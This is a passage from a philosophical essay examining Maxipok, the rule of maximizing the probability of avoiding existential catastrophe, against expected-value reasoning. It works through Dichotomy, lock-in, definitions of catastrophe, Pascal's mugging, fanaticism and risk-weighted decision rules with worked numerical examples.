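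If K_b is 1 and there are no other existential risks, P rises from 0.99 to 1 and K falls from 1 to 0.95. The existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = +0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05) = −0.05. So the net impact of the world government is −0.04, but someone following Maxipok would support it. The net impact would still be negative if there were other risks that the government didn't affect. For example, an independent 20% chance of some other existential catastrophe would shrink both parts by a fifth, making the total −0.032.

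A defender of Maxipok could reasonably point out that the 5% loss in the example is certain and moderate. An actual world government might instead have a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroys nearly all the future's value, and otherwise do no harm. Its expected value would still be 0.95, but P would fall from 0.99 to 0.95, so someone following Maxipok would oppose it. Many real worries about concentrated power involve both kinds of loss, so how badly the rule goes wrong depends on how much of the expected loss comes from outcomes that count as catastrophes.

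The result also depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. Short of extinction, only a drastic loss of potential counts, and Forethought takes "drastic" to mean roughly as bad as extinction, which a 5% loss clearly isn't. Suppose the threshold is losing half of the future's value. A world government that reduced that value by 49% would still be an OK outcome, and worth accepting to remove a 1% risk of extinction, but one that reduced it by 51% would itself be an existential catastrophe. Any utility function with a step has this problem, but here the outcomes on either side of the step could differ by only a small fraction of an enormous future.

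K is an average over the futures that avoid catastrophe, so it can fall because an action rescues some mediocre ones. Suppose P is 0.80 and K is 1, and a project saves another 5% of possible futures, each worth 0.5, without affecting the rest. P rises to 0.85 and K falls to about 0.97. The existential impact is 0.05 and the trajectory impact is about −0.025. The total of +0.025 is correct, but the negative trajectory impact doesn't mean that the project made any future worse.

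### How much value a safer option can give up

An option breaks even with the baseline when PₓKₓ = P_bK_b. The largest proportional loss of K that a higher chance of avoiding catastrophe can justify is therefore

1 − Kₓ/K_b = 1 − P_b/Pₓ = (Pₓ − P_b)/Pₓ.

Raising P from 0.80 to 0.85, for example, is worth at most 0.05/0.85, or 5.9% of K. Here are some other cases:

| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Largest loss of K worth accepting |
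|---|---|
| from 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.0% |
| from 0.80 to 0.85 | 5.9% |
| from 0.50 to 0.55 | 9.1% |
| from 0.10 to 0.15 | 33.3% |

Someone following Maxipok would accept any loss of K in all four rows, as long as the result still counted as OK. This is a worse mistake in the first row than in the last. If catastrophe is likely, adding a few percentage points to our chance of a good future is a large proportional increase. Improvements to K are also worth less in absolute terms, because we benefit from them only if we avoid catastrophe. Both effects bring Maxipok closer to maximizing expected value.

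Reducing risk can also increase expected value more when the risk is high. Eliminating all remaining risk would increase expected value by only about 1% if P is 0.99, but would multiply it by five if P is 0.20. An action that makes the surviving futures 10% better increases expected value by 10% in either case.

People who disagree about the risk should therefore disagree about how closely to follow Maxipok. For example, the surveyed AI safety leaders' estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment ranged from 5% to 95%. If we treat those as estimates of existential catastrophe, the most optimistic respondent should give up at most about 1% of K to reduce the risk by one percentage point, while the most pessimistic should give up as much as 17%.

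The comparison assumes that a project adds the same number of percentage points whatever the baseline. If it increases P by a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.55 or from 0.10 to 0.11, the largest loss worth accepting is 9.1% in both cases. To justify a larger sacrifice, a pessimist has to show both that the risk is large and that the project would still add a substantial amount to a small chance.

### When some catastrophes are worse than others

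All of this treats every existential catastrophe as worth zero. But painless extinction, a permanent dictatorship and a future full of suffering are very different outcomes. Let L be the expected value of the future if there is a catastrophe. An action's expected value is then

PₓKₓ + (1 − Pₓ)Lₓ,

and its gain over the baseline has three parts:

(Pₓ − P_b)(K_b − L_b) + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) + (1 − Pₓ)(Lₓ − L_b).

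The first part shows that preventing a catastrophe is worth the difference in value between success and failure, so prevention matters more when failure is worse than nothing. The third part is the gain from making failures less bad. Maxipok also leaves out this gain because it treats all outcomes below the target as equal.

For example, suppose that K is 1 and there are two plans:

- Plan 1 avoids catastrophe with probability 0.90, and failure means painless extinction, with L = 0.
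- Plan 2 avoids catastrophe with probability 0.91, and failure means a future of lasting misery, with L = −1.

Plan 1 has an expected value of 0.90, and plan 2 has an expected value of 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. Plan 2 is still better under Maxipok because its chance of an acceptable outcome is one percentage point higher. To justify plan 2 on expected value, its failures would have to be no worse than about −0.11, meaning the bad future is at most about a ninth as bad as the good one is good.

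High risk makes this problem worse. The weight on improving K is Pₓ, and the weight on improving L is 1 − Pₓ. If P is only 0.10, improving how failures turn out is worth nine times as much as improving how successes turn out by the same amount. So a pessimist has less reason to worry that Maxipok ignores how good successful futures are, but more reason to worry that it ignores how bad failures are. The pessimist can ignore both only if failures are all about equally bad or nobody can do much to change them. In the e-mail that Beckstead published, Bostrom agreed that reducing the probability of outcomes with negative value is "obviously important", and said that a more careful analysis should include effects the simple concept of existential risk doesn't capture.

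### Yudkowsky's version in log odds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks humanity is very unlikely to survive advanced AI, has proposed measuring efforts by how much they increase our log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p). The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives a score in bits, so each doubling of the odds adds one bit. The proposal is partly meant to motivate people. Someone who thinks our chance is one in a million may see little point in doubling it, but doing so adds about as many bits as going from 1% to 2%.

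Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so if each option has a single known probability of survival, ranking the options by log odds gives the same order as ranking them by probability. A desperate gamble that really did offer the best chance would come first on both scales. Yudkowsky's objection to desperate gambles is instead that people who feel doomed talk themselves into schemes that almost certainly won't work and often do harm.

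The two scales can rank projects differently when we don't know the baseline and average over the possibilities. Suppose our chance of survival is equally likely to be 50%, because AI is fairly easy to control, or 1%, because it is very hard. One project would raise the 50% to 55% and do nothing in the hard case. Another would raise the 1% to 2% and do nothing in the easy case.

| Project | Average gain in probability | Average gain in log odds |
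|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% in the easy case | 2.5 percentage points | 0.14 bits |
| 1% to 2% in the hard case | 0.5 percentage points | 0.51 bits |

The first project raises our overall chance of survival five times as much as the second, but the second has the higher average in log odds. Someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the first.

Averaging log odds can make information look harmful. Suppose our chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is 10%, and a free test will tell us whether it is 1% or 19%, with each result equally likely. The average probability after the test is still 10%, but the average log odds (base 2) fall from about −3.2 to −4.4. Someone maximizing that average would therefore refuse the test, even if the result might help them choose a better plan. Averaging the probabilities first and then converting to log odds fixes this, because it ranks options the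 same way probability does.

Log odds are more useful for dividing credit among many people who contribute to the same goal. Suppose that the chance of survival starts at 1% and seven groups each double the odds. Together they raise the chance to about 56%. The first group adds about one percentage point and the seventh adds about 17, although each doubled the odds and they could have acted in any order.

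## Do possible futures divide into very good and nearly worthless ones?

Maxipok ignores how good a future is once it counts as OK. This would do little harm if all OK futures were about equally good. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi argue against a premise they call **Dichotomy**, under which OK futures would be about equally good.

### The premise and what it needs

Dichotomy is a claim about how much difference intelligent life that began with humans makes to the value of the universe. If Dichotomy is true, a graph of how likely each amount is has one peak near zero, another at some high value, and very little in between, and it keeps this shape whatever we do. If we could bring about a future between the two peaks, Dichotomy would be false, even if no such future would happen otherwise.

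Maxipok follows only if we can also meaningfully change the probability of ending up in the low cluster, and if differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi accept both assumptions.

Whether good futures differ "meaningfully" in value depends on how much we can reduce the risk of a bad one. Suppose every good future is worth between 0.98 and 1, every bad one is worth nothing, and the chance of a good one is 80%. Raising the average value of a good future from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.008 to expected value. Matching that would require cutting the risk of a bad future by about 0.8 percentage points. If we can cut it by at most 0.1 percentage points, even this tight clustering doesn't justify Maxipok.

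Dichotomy also looks doubtful at first sight. Suppose an immortal dictator takes permanent control of the world. The dictator might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between, and the value of the future would vary accordingly. A defender of Dichotomy has to explain why futures of intermediate value are very unlikely.

### Whether surviving civilizations converge

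One explanation is that any decent civilization will eventually become an excellent one. Bostrom has written that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would eventually achieve about 90%.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) sets out the best case for this. Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes and bad reasoning, which superintelligent advisers could correct. Great wealth could also make people more generous, because selfish wants level off faster than moral ones. Suppose someone's utility is ln(x) + 0.001y, where x is their spending on themselves and y is their spending on doing good. They care very little about doing good, but once they have spent 1,000 units on themselves, they get more utility from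 spending the rest on doing good. With a million units, they would give away 99.9%.

But some selfish wants may never level off. People might always want more years of life, more copies of themselves or more galaxies to own. Others might spend everything on a mistaken moral cause, such as building endless temples to their god. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. It estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. This is only weak evidence about people millions of times richer, but it shows that people can have far more than they could ever consume and still not give most of it away.

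The dictator is a hard case for convergence whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the dictator might learn them and not care, or refuse to hear the arguments for fear of being persuaded. If there aren't, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same view. Even two people who want to maximize pleasure would, to converge, have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently.

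Surveys don't show a general convergence of values. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) analyzed answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Values diverged globally, especially on tolerance and self-expression, while neighboring countries grew more alike. Data from forty years of ordinary politics can't show what people would believe after centuries of reflection with better advisers, but the results don't support the idea that growing richer is enough to make people's values converge.

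Trade might produce excellent futures without moral agreement. For example, people with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way, while those who want as many happy lives as possible take all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. This fails if so few people hold the correct moral view that they have nothing to trade with, or if some groups extort others by threatening to create what their victims most hate. After weighing such arguments, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at 5–10% of what it could be, up from an earlier estimate of less than 1%.

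That estimate is central to Better Futures, the Forethought series that includes the essay. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, illustrates it by supposing that we have an 80% chance of surviving and that a surviving future would achieve 10% of the best feasible value on average. Guaranteeing survival would then raise expected value from 0.08 to 0.10, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain 36 times as large. But this compares complete solutions to both problems and leaves out how much progress anyone could make on either, which is where MacAskill says the argument fails if it does fail.

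A low average isn't by itself evidence against Dichotomy. Surviving futures would average 10% if each achieved about 10%, but also if one in ten were nearly perfect and the rest nearly worthless. In the second case, Dichotomy could be true, but humanity would survive in most futures in the low cluster.

### Whether value has a low ceiling

Another argument for Dichotomy is that a future could be about as good as possible without being vast or perfect. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Most people would not give this up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If that preference is right, no future could be a thousand times as good as common-sense utopia.

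To see how a ceiling works, let w be total well-being, measured in common-sense utopias, and let its value be

V = w/(1 + w).

One common-sense utopia is halfway to the ceiling of 1, and nine are 90% of the way there. If most surviving civilizations would produce at least nine, nearly all of them would be in the high cluster. The ceiling has to be low enough for this to happen, but high enough that we aren't already close to it, or the future would have little left to add.

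Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, argues that most theories with a ceiling don't make excellent futures easy to reach. If w covers the entire universe, it probably includes a huge number of alien lives. With no aliens, a second common-sense utopia raises V from 0.50 to 0.67, so it adds only a third as much as the first. But if aliens already have the equivalent of 1,000 such utopias, our second adds 99.8% as much as our first. The ceiling then barely affects our choices, and getting close to the best we could do would take nearly all the resources we can reach.

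We could avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. We then have to decide how to count bad things. Suppose one future contains ten units of good and one of bad, and another contains five units of good and no bad. If we apply the formula to goods and bads separately and then subtract, the first future scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second scores 0.83. If we subtract first and then apply the formula, the first scores 0.90 and the second still scores 0.83, so the first is better.

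Counting goods and bads separately lets even a tiny amount of bad greatly reduce a future's value. If humanity filled 10²² star systems with wonderful lives and one more with equally terrible lives, the goods would score almost 1 and the bads −0.5, so the future would get only about half the possible value. Subtracting bads from goods first avoids that problem, but it has the strange result that adding a single common-sense utopia to a future with enormous, exactly balanced amounts of joy and misery would raise its value from zero to half the maximum.

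It is also hard to believe there is a limit to how bad things can get. MacAskill and Assadi imagine an "infernotopia" in which the whole solar system supports beings who live long lives of excruciating pain. Someone could deploy a technology that would end this civilization painlessly with probability p, and otherwise make it ten times as large. If a hell ten times the size is ten times as bad, deploying it is right only if p is above 90%. (The article has "less than 0.1", which is the condition for the probability of the larger hell, not for p.) Few people would deploy it at a much lower p on the grounds that things were already about as bad as they could be.

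If goodness has a ceiling and badness has no floor, Dichotomy loses its support, because bad futures could vary enormously in value. Avoiding extinction could then be a mistake. If common-sense utopia is near the ceiling, using all 10²² reachable star systems to create misery would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good, so a one in 10²² chance of it would make survival bad in expectation. A defender could reply that beings with any control over their lives would not stay in such a hell, but they would need to be extraordinarily confident of this. Anyone who adopts a ceiling to keep tiny probabilities from dominating their decisions would find that tiny probabilities of hell still dominate them.

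### Whether the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

Dichotomy could also be true because the best use of resources is far better than nearly all others. "Valorium" is a name for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If valorium is thousands of times better than its likely alternatives, a future in which a civilization fills the galaxies with it is enormously good, and other futures are nearly worthless by comparison.

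In the precise version of this claim, positive uses of resources that fall clearly short of the best are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much per unit. Whether this is true depends on how civilizations are likely to use resources. MacAskill and Assadi warn that it doesn't follow from the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, since almost all of them are also not cars, and General Motors still makes cars.

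Human experience gives mixed evidence on whether some experiences could be vastly better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But our perception of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way. Most people would probably also prefer ten years as good as the best moments of their lives to three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of feeling neither good nor bad. If the best possible experience were several thousand times better than the best we know, that preference would be a mistake. But we didn't evolve to be happy, so our own experience may be weak evidence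 of how good other minds could feel.

MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Dichotomy, while *No Easy Eutopia* considers something similar likely. In its model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average value is 1/32, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them is worth 0.48. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticizes the model for leaving out futures that are worse than nothing. The model also doesn't produce Dichotomy, because its distribution of values has a long tail but only one peak, near zero.

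A low ceiling on value and the superiority of valorium would each support Dichotomy, but they put common-sense utopia in different clusters. It belongs in the high cluster if the ceiling is low, but in the low cluster, as an existential catastrophe, if valorium is thousands of times better than anything else. Someone who gives each of these views a 30% chance of being true may be 60% confident in Dichotomy and still not know whether, under Maxipok, they should pursue common-sense utopia or avoid it.

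### Divided resources and uncertain theories

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of space and want different things. If the groups that produce valorium have 30% of the resources, the future has about 30% of the possible value. Increasing their share to 31% would add one percentage point, which is too small a change to count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

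This objection is weaker if thousands of independent groups divide space among themselves. The good and bad groups would average out to about the same total value in nearly every future, so surviving futures would still cluster around that value. But Dichotomy also requires that we can't change that value, and anyone who could influence which groups take part, or how much each receives, could change it.

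MacAskill and Assadi then consider uncertainty about how futures are distributed. If we think futures might form two clusters but might instead be spread evenly, averaging the two distributions puts plenty of futures in the middle, so even modest doubts about Dichotomy seem enough to defeat it.

They reject this simple argument themselves, because more could be at stake if Dichotomy is true. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the best futures are worth 1,000 and all others nothing, and an 80% chance that futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If Dichotomy is true, making a best future one percentage point more likely adds 0.2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 2 in expectation. If futures are spread evenly, improving the future can gain at most 1, which adds at most 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. In this example, we should act almost as if Dichotomy were true, although it probably isn't.

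Whether the best futures are worth so much more under Dichotomy depends on how we compare value between moral theories. MacAskill and Assadi examine several methods, and a low ceiling doesn't make the best futures better than they would be without one on any of them. The valorium view has higher stakes on two of the methods. But a more extreme view, on which valorium is 100,000 times better than the alternatives, would then have even higher stakes, and we can hardly be a hundred times less confident in it than in the version with a factor of 1,000. If we repeat this step, ever more extreme views dominate, and the expected value of the best use of resources has no finite limit. This is a good reason to distrust these two methods, though it doesn't tell us which one to use instead.

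The choice of method can decide what we should do. *No Easy Eutopia* compares two options:

| Outcome | Safer option | More ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

Forethought gives equal weight to three moral theories, two of which cap how good an outcome can be. If all three agree on how much better the best future is than extinction, the safer option is far better. If we instead match the theories in pairs, based on the kinds of outcome they seem to value alike, the ambitious option is far better. Which option is better therefore depends on how to compare value across moral theories, an unsettled philosophical question.

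### Whether anything except catastrophe lasts

A different argument for maxipok is that only catastrophes have permanent effects. On this view, even world wars and global dictatorships make no predictable difference in the very long run. But MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support the narrower rule of maximizing the chance that a civilization of human origin survives. That rule gives no reason to prevent an AI takeover, because AIs that replaced us would continue a civilization that humans began.

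They also think that some non-catastrophic changes could last. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as ours, could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its current goals against the original version. Settling space could also make the division of power permanent, if the distances between stars make each star system easy to defend. Shorter-lived changes could matter by influencing which changes become permanent. A dictator who holds power for 10 years might use the time to secure another 20, and AGI might arrive before those 20 years end.

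Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds other possible causes of such "lock-in", including the first immortal beings and people's ability to modify themselves in lasting ways. MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI taking power from humans.

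These are personal judgments about technologies that don't exist yet. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) also argues that advanced technology could remove ordinary causes of change, such as aging and death, but notes that competition between societies might prevent lock-in. He calls his main earlier discussion of the subject "pretty hand-wavy".

Even unlikely lock-in can matter. If an institution has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and a better design would then make the future 2% more valuable, the expected gain is 0.2%. When catastrophe is otherwise unlikely, that is about as good as cutting existential risk by 0.2 percentage points. The harder part may be knowing which design is better, since a mistake could be just as permanent.

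### Aiming for good decision-making

Existential risk researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt roughly accepts Dichotomy but still thinks Maxipok is incomplete. In *Beyond Maxipok* he argues that a great future requires getting many decisions right, which nobody would do by luck. It therefore needs a reliable decision-making process, and such a process would probably get nearly everything right.

This would restore the second peak missing from the five-factor model. Futures shaped by chance would still average about 0.03, but a process that scored 0.98 on every factor would achieve about 0.90. Cotton-Barratt allows for a few intermediate futures in which groups divide up space. His argument relies partly on the idea that good reasoners will converge morally, so he still needs to address the case of the dictator who reasons well but doesn't care.

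His second target, alongside avoiding catastrophe, is "good reflective governance", a state with good enough values and habits of reflection to correct its own mistakes. Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and a 10% chance of reaching this state if we do, for 8% overall. Raising the chance of survival to 84% increases the total to 8.4%. Raising the chance of good governance to 12% instead increases it to 9.6%, though the change is half as many percentage points. Under maxipok, improving survival would be the better project if both kinds of surviving future count as OK.

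Cotton-Barratt doesn't think anyone knows enough to design such a government now. A thoughtful dictatorship with a serious moral blind spot could be just as stable, so committing early would be dangerous. He prefers to encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, which should help whatever the details turn out to be. In the Better Futures series, MacAskill proposes a similar goal that he calls "viatopia", a state with very low existential risk in which many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open.

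Replying to MacAskill and Assadi in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, Cotton-Barratt objects that they make Maxipok much stronger than the rule he used to accept. He argues that a rule of thumb needs only a weaker version of Dichotomy. The version he finds plausible is that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes.

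How well Maxipok works would then depend on the exceptions. Suppose 80% of harmful lock-ins destroy 95% of the future's value and the rest destroy half. The first group accounts for about 88% of the expected loss, so someone who focused only on these catastrophes would still address most of the problem. Ignoring the moderate lock-ins would be a much larger mistake if they were far easier to prevent than the catastrophic ones.

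### Defining catastrophe by expected value

This defense counts a peaceful but permanently mediocre civilization as an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers what the term should cover. Her preferred definition is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. If E is expected value, the loss is large enough when

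E(before) − E(after) > α × [E(before) − E(extinction)],

where E(extinction) is what it would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α could reasonably be 50% or 90%.

Bostrom's definition refers instead to humanity's "potential". Greaves concludes that the most sensible meaning of this is expected value. She argues that it can't mean the best future still possible. If a terrible world dictatorship had a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best future would still be possible, but almost all the expected value would be gone. It also can't mean how well we would do if we always acted for the best, because much of the danger of dictatorship is that people won't act that way.

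Greaves's definition also distinguishes causing a catastrophe from discovering one. If AI has secretly made a dictatorship permanent, people who find out will lower their expectations, but the discovery doesn't make the future worse. She therefore considers what an event would cause, judged by the available evidence, and not what it would reveal.

Using expected value makes the definition depend on how optimistic we were beforehand. In MacAskill's example, expected value is 0.08. Being locked into a civilization worth 0.05 would lose 37.5% of that, so it isn't a catastrophe if α is 50%, even though it would rule out 95% of the best feasible value. An optimist who had expected 0.8 would call the same event a catastrophe. Greaves also discusses an "existential eucatastrophe", which increases expected value by at least about as much as humanity's future was already worth. Securing a future worth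 0.9 would qualify in MacAskill's example, but not for the optimist.

Someone could use Greaves's definition to defend Maxipok, though she doesn't do so herself. Any lock-in that destroyed most of the future's expected value would count as an existential catastrophe, so it couldn't be a counterexample. Smaller losses, such as the 5% in the world-government example, would remain a problem unless α was very small. As α approaches zero, everything that permanently lowers expected value becomes a catastrophe, and Maxipok becomes little more than an instruction not to lower expected value. It would then be true almost by definition but useless as a shortcut, because people would have to calculate expected value before applying it.

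The rule is useful only if catastrophe is described in a way that people can apply without that calculation, such as extinction, AI takeover or permanent dictatorship. Greaves notes that anyone who writes such a description relies on their own moral and factual beliefs about which outcomes matter most. Someone who expects valorium to be thousands of times better than anything else would have to count common-sense utopia as a catastrophe.

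## Very small probabilities of very large gains

A future thousands of times better than any other can dominate an expected-value calculation even if it will almost certainly never happen. Many people distrust expected value for this reason. Maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome instead keeps very large gains from dominating the decision, but it leaves the decision sensitive to tiny probabilities in another way.

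### The St. Petersburg game

Someone flips a fair coin until it lands tails, and you win 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone maximizing expected money would pay any finite price to play, although the chance of winning $1,000 or more is only 1 in 512.

No real casino could pay the larger prizes. If the casino can pay at most 2²⁰ dollars (about a million), the game's expected payout is $21. If your utility is the logarithm of your winnings, the game is only as good as a guaranteed $4. But neither answer helps if the prizes are in utility or lives saved, unless there is a limit on how good a prize can be.

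Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, uses such games to show how unlimited willingness to bet on tiny chances of huge gains can leave you worse off. If you value the game above every prize it offers, you will trade whatever you win, plus a small fee, for a new ticket. You then hold the same gamble you started with, minus the fee, and you could have predicted this before the first flip.

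### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Bostrom turned into a short dialogue in 2009, an unarmed mugger promises a huge benefit in return for money. Suppose a stranger asks for $5 and says he will use magical powers to save ten trillion lives, and you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth. Giving him the $5 would then save 0.01 lives in expectation. A good health charity saves a life for about $3,500, so the same $5 would save about 0.0014 lives there. Maximizing expected value therefore means paying the stranger, and if you lower your probability, he can make up for it by promising to save more lives.

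The reply that bigger promises are less believable works only if the probability you assign to a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows, which is hard to justify. If you would believe him after he took you through a portal and spent a week showing you the people he meant to save, then you can't now think his story vastly less likely than hallucinating such a week. The chance of that hallucination doesn't keep shrinking as he promises to save more people.

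Philosophers call a theory **fanatical** if, for any probability ε above zero and any sure benefit v, there is some finite prize V so large that an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if value has no upper limit, because any V above v/ε is large enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor who can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria or to fund research that might, in the very distant future, let blissful minds run on an exotic form of matter forever. Expected value favors the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

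### When the future has no expected value

Expected value can also fail to exist. Suppose a game pays 2 with probability ½, −2 with probability ¼, 8/3 with probability ⅛, and so on, so that multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …. Added in that order, the sum approaches 0.69. But the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses, so reordering the terms can produce any total.

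Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the future may have no defined expected value. In his model, civilization spreads to settlements too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Each settlement may die out or found a new one, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. A few such civilizations last so long that the average combined lifetime of the settlements is infinite. Those long futures could be wonderful or miserable, so the calculation contains an infinite gain and an infinite loss, and there is no correct way to subtract one from the other.

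If this model has any chance of being right, then no option has an expected value, whatever else we believe. We couldn't say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical effects on the future are equally good. Wilkinson calls the model very speculative, but it's hard to be certain about what will be physically possible in a billion years.

One way to avoid the problem is to let utility level off as futures become extremely good or bad. A target is an extreme case of this, and the probability of reaching it is always defined. Wilkinson prefers to extend expected value. He leaves out the best and worst outcomes up to some small probability, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the excluded probability goes to zero. This restores sensible comparisons. But if long futures are more likely to be good than bad, his method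 also implies that any increase in our chance of reaching one, however small, outweighs any finite benefit to people alive now.

### What a target fixes

Under the probability-of-success rule, every outcome has a utility of 0 or 1, so no prize can make up for a large loss in the chance of success. If the target is to save at least one life, a rescue that is sure to succeed scores 1 and the stranger's offer scores one in a quadrillion, however many lives he promises.

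Tarsney thinks it can be reasonable to care about a target in this way. In his example, a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and we have resources for only one of two spacecraft. The first works only if one theory of physics is true, and the second only if an equally likely rival theory is true. The first theory also implies that the universe contains millions of other civilizations, while the rival theory implies that we are probably alone.

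Both spacecraft give humanity a 50% chance of surviving, so they are equally good if we simply add up the value of all lives. But the second makes it very likely that some civilization will survive, because the universe is full of others even if humanity dies out. With the first, there is a 50% chance that nobody is left in the universe. Choosing the second seems sensible, and the goal of having at least one flourishing civilization explains why.

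### What a target doesn't fix

Someone following the rule would still gamble when no sure option can reach the target, however small the chance of success. If the target is saving a million lives, the stranger only has to promise to save a million. The rule's follower would then take his one-in-a-quadrillion chance over the certain rescue of 999,999 people. An expected value maximizer would turn the stranger down, because his offer saves only a billionth of a life in expectation.

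Maxipok has a similar problem if people apply it strictly. Suppose one policy will certainly save a million lives without affecting the chance of existential catastrophe, and another will do nothing except lower that chance by one in a trillion. A strict follower of Maxipok has to choose the second, but the first may still have the higher expected value. If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, the future contains 10¹⁷ lives, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth 100,000 lives in expectation. The future would have to be more than ten times larger for the second policy to have the higher expected value.

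Tarsney points out that there is a tiny chance you are carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen that will wipe out humanity. If the future is large enough, maximizing expected value could require you to avoid restaurants forever and wear protective equipment to work. Maxipok as a strict rule would require this however small the future was, unless the precautions raised the risk in some other way. People who treat Maxipok as a rule of thumb needn't go this far, but they need some way to weigh small changes in risk against other benefits.

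Someone who always ignores small enough changes in probability can accept a series of trades that each seem like an improvement but together make every future worse. For example, someone might face 1,000 equally likely futures, each worth 1,000, and think that a 1-in-1,000 change in probability never outweighs a gain of 1 in every future. They would then accept a trade that adds 1 to every future and takes 1,001 away from a single one. If they accept this trade 1,000 times, with the 1,001 taken from a different future each time, every future gains 1,000 and loses 1,001, so its value falls from 1,000 to 999. This is a variation on Tarsney's proof that always ignoring small enough changes makes preferences circular, provided that any outcome could be better and that people prefer better outcomes.

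### Cutoffs, risk weights and background uncertainty

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Nick Smith have each defended ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some cutoff. A simple cutoff fails in a lottery with a billion tickets, where every ticket's chance of winning could fall below it. Smith's preferred version avoids this problem by applying only to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, so it handles the St. Petersburg game but not the mugger. A better version ignores, say, the best and worst 0.01% of each option's possible results. But this makes no difference when a project lowers a 10% risk by one in a trillion, because neither catastrophe nor survival falls entirely within the ignored part.

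A cutoff could instead apply to the difference a person makes. The main objection is that small differences add up. If 10,000 donors can each lower a risk by one in a million, together they can lower it by one percentage point, but none of them will give if each ignores chances that small.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility keeps every outcome but changes the weights. You start with the worst outcome's utility and add each possible improvement, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r describes your attitude to risk. For example, Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. The expected number of cures is slightly higher for the gamble, at 1.01. But if r(p) = p², the gamble's weight falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 and its score falls to about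 0.01, so the certain cure, which scores 1, is much better.

This makes long shots less attractive without ruling them out. With the same r, a 1% chance of curing more than 10,000 people would win, and however small the probability, a large enough prize would still win. To block fanaticism, either r has to be zero for small probabilities, which amounts to a cutoff, or utility needs an upper limit. Risk aversion can also make small reductions in the risk of catastrophe more valuable. If avoiding catastrophe is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, raising the chance of avoiding it from 80% to 81% adds 0.01 to expected value but 0.016 to the risk-weighted score.

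Tarsney's approach relies on a weaker principle, **stochastic dominance**. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. People can therefore agree on the dominant option without agreeing on which level to aim for.

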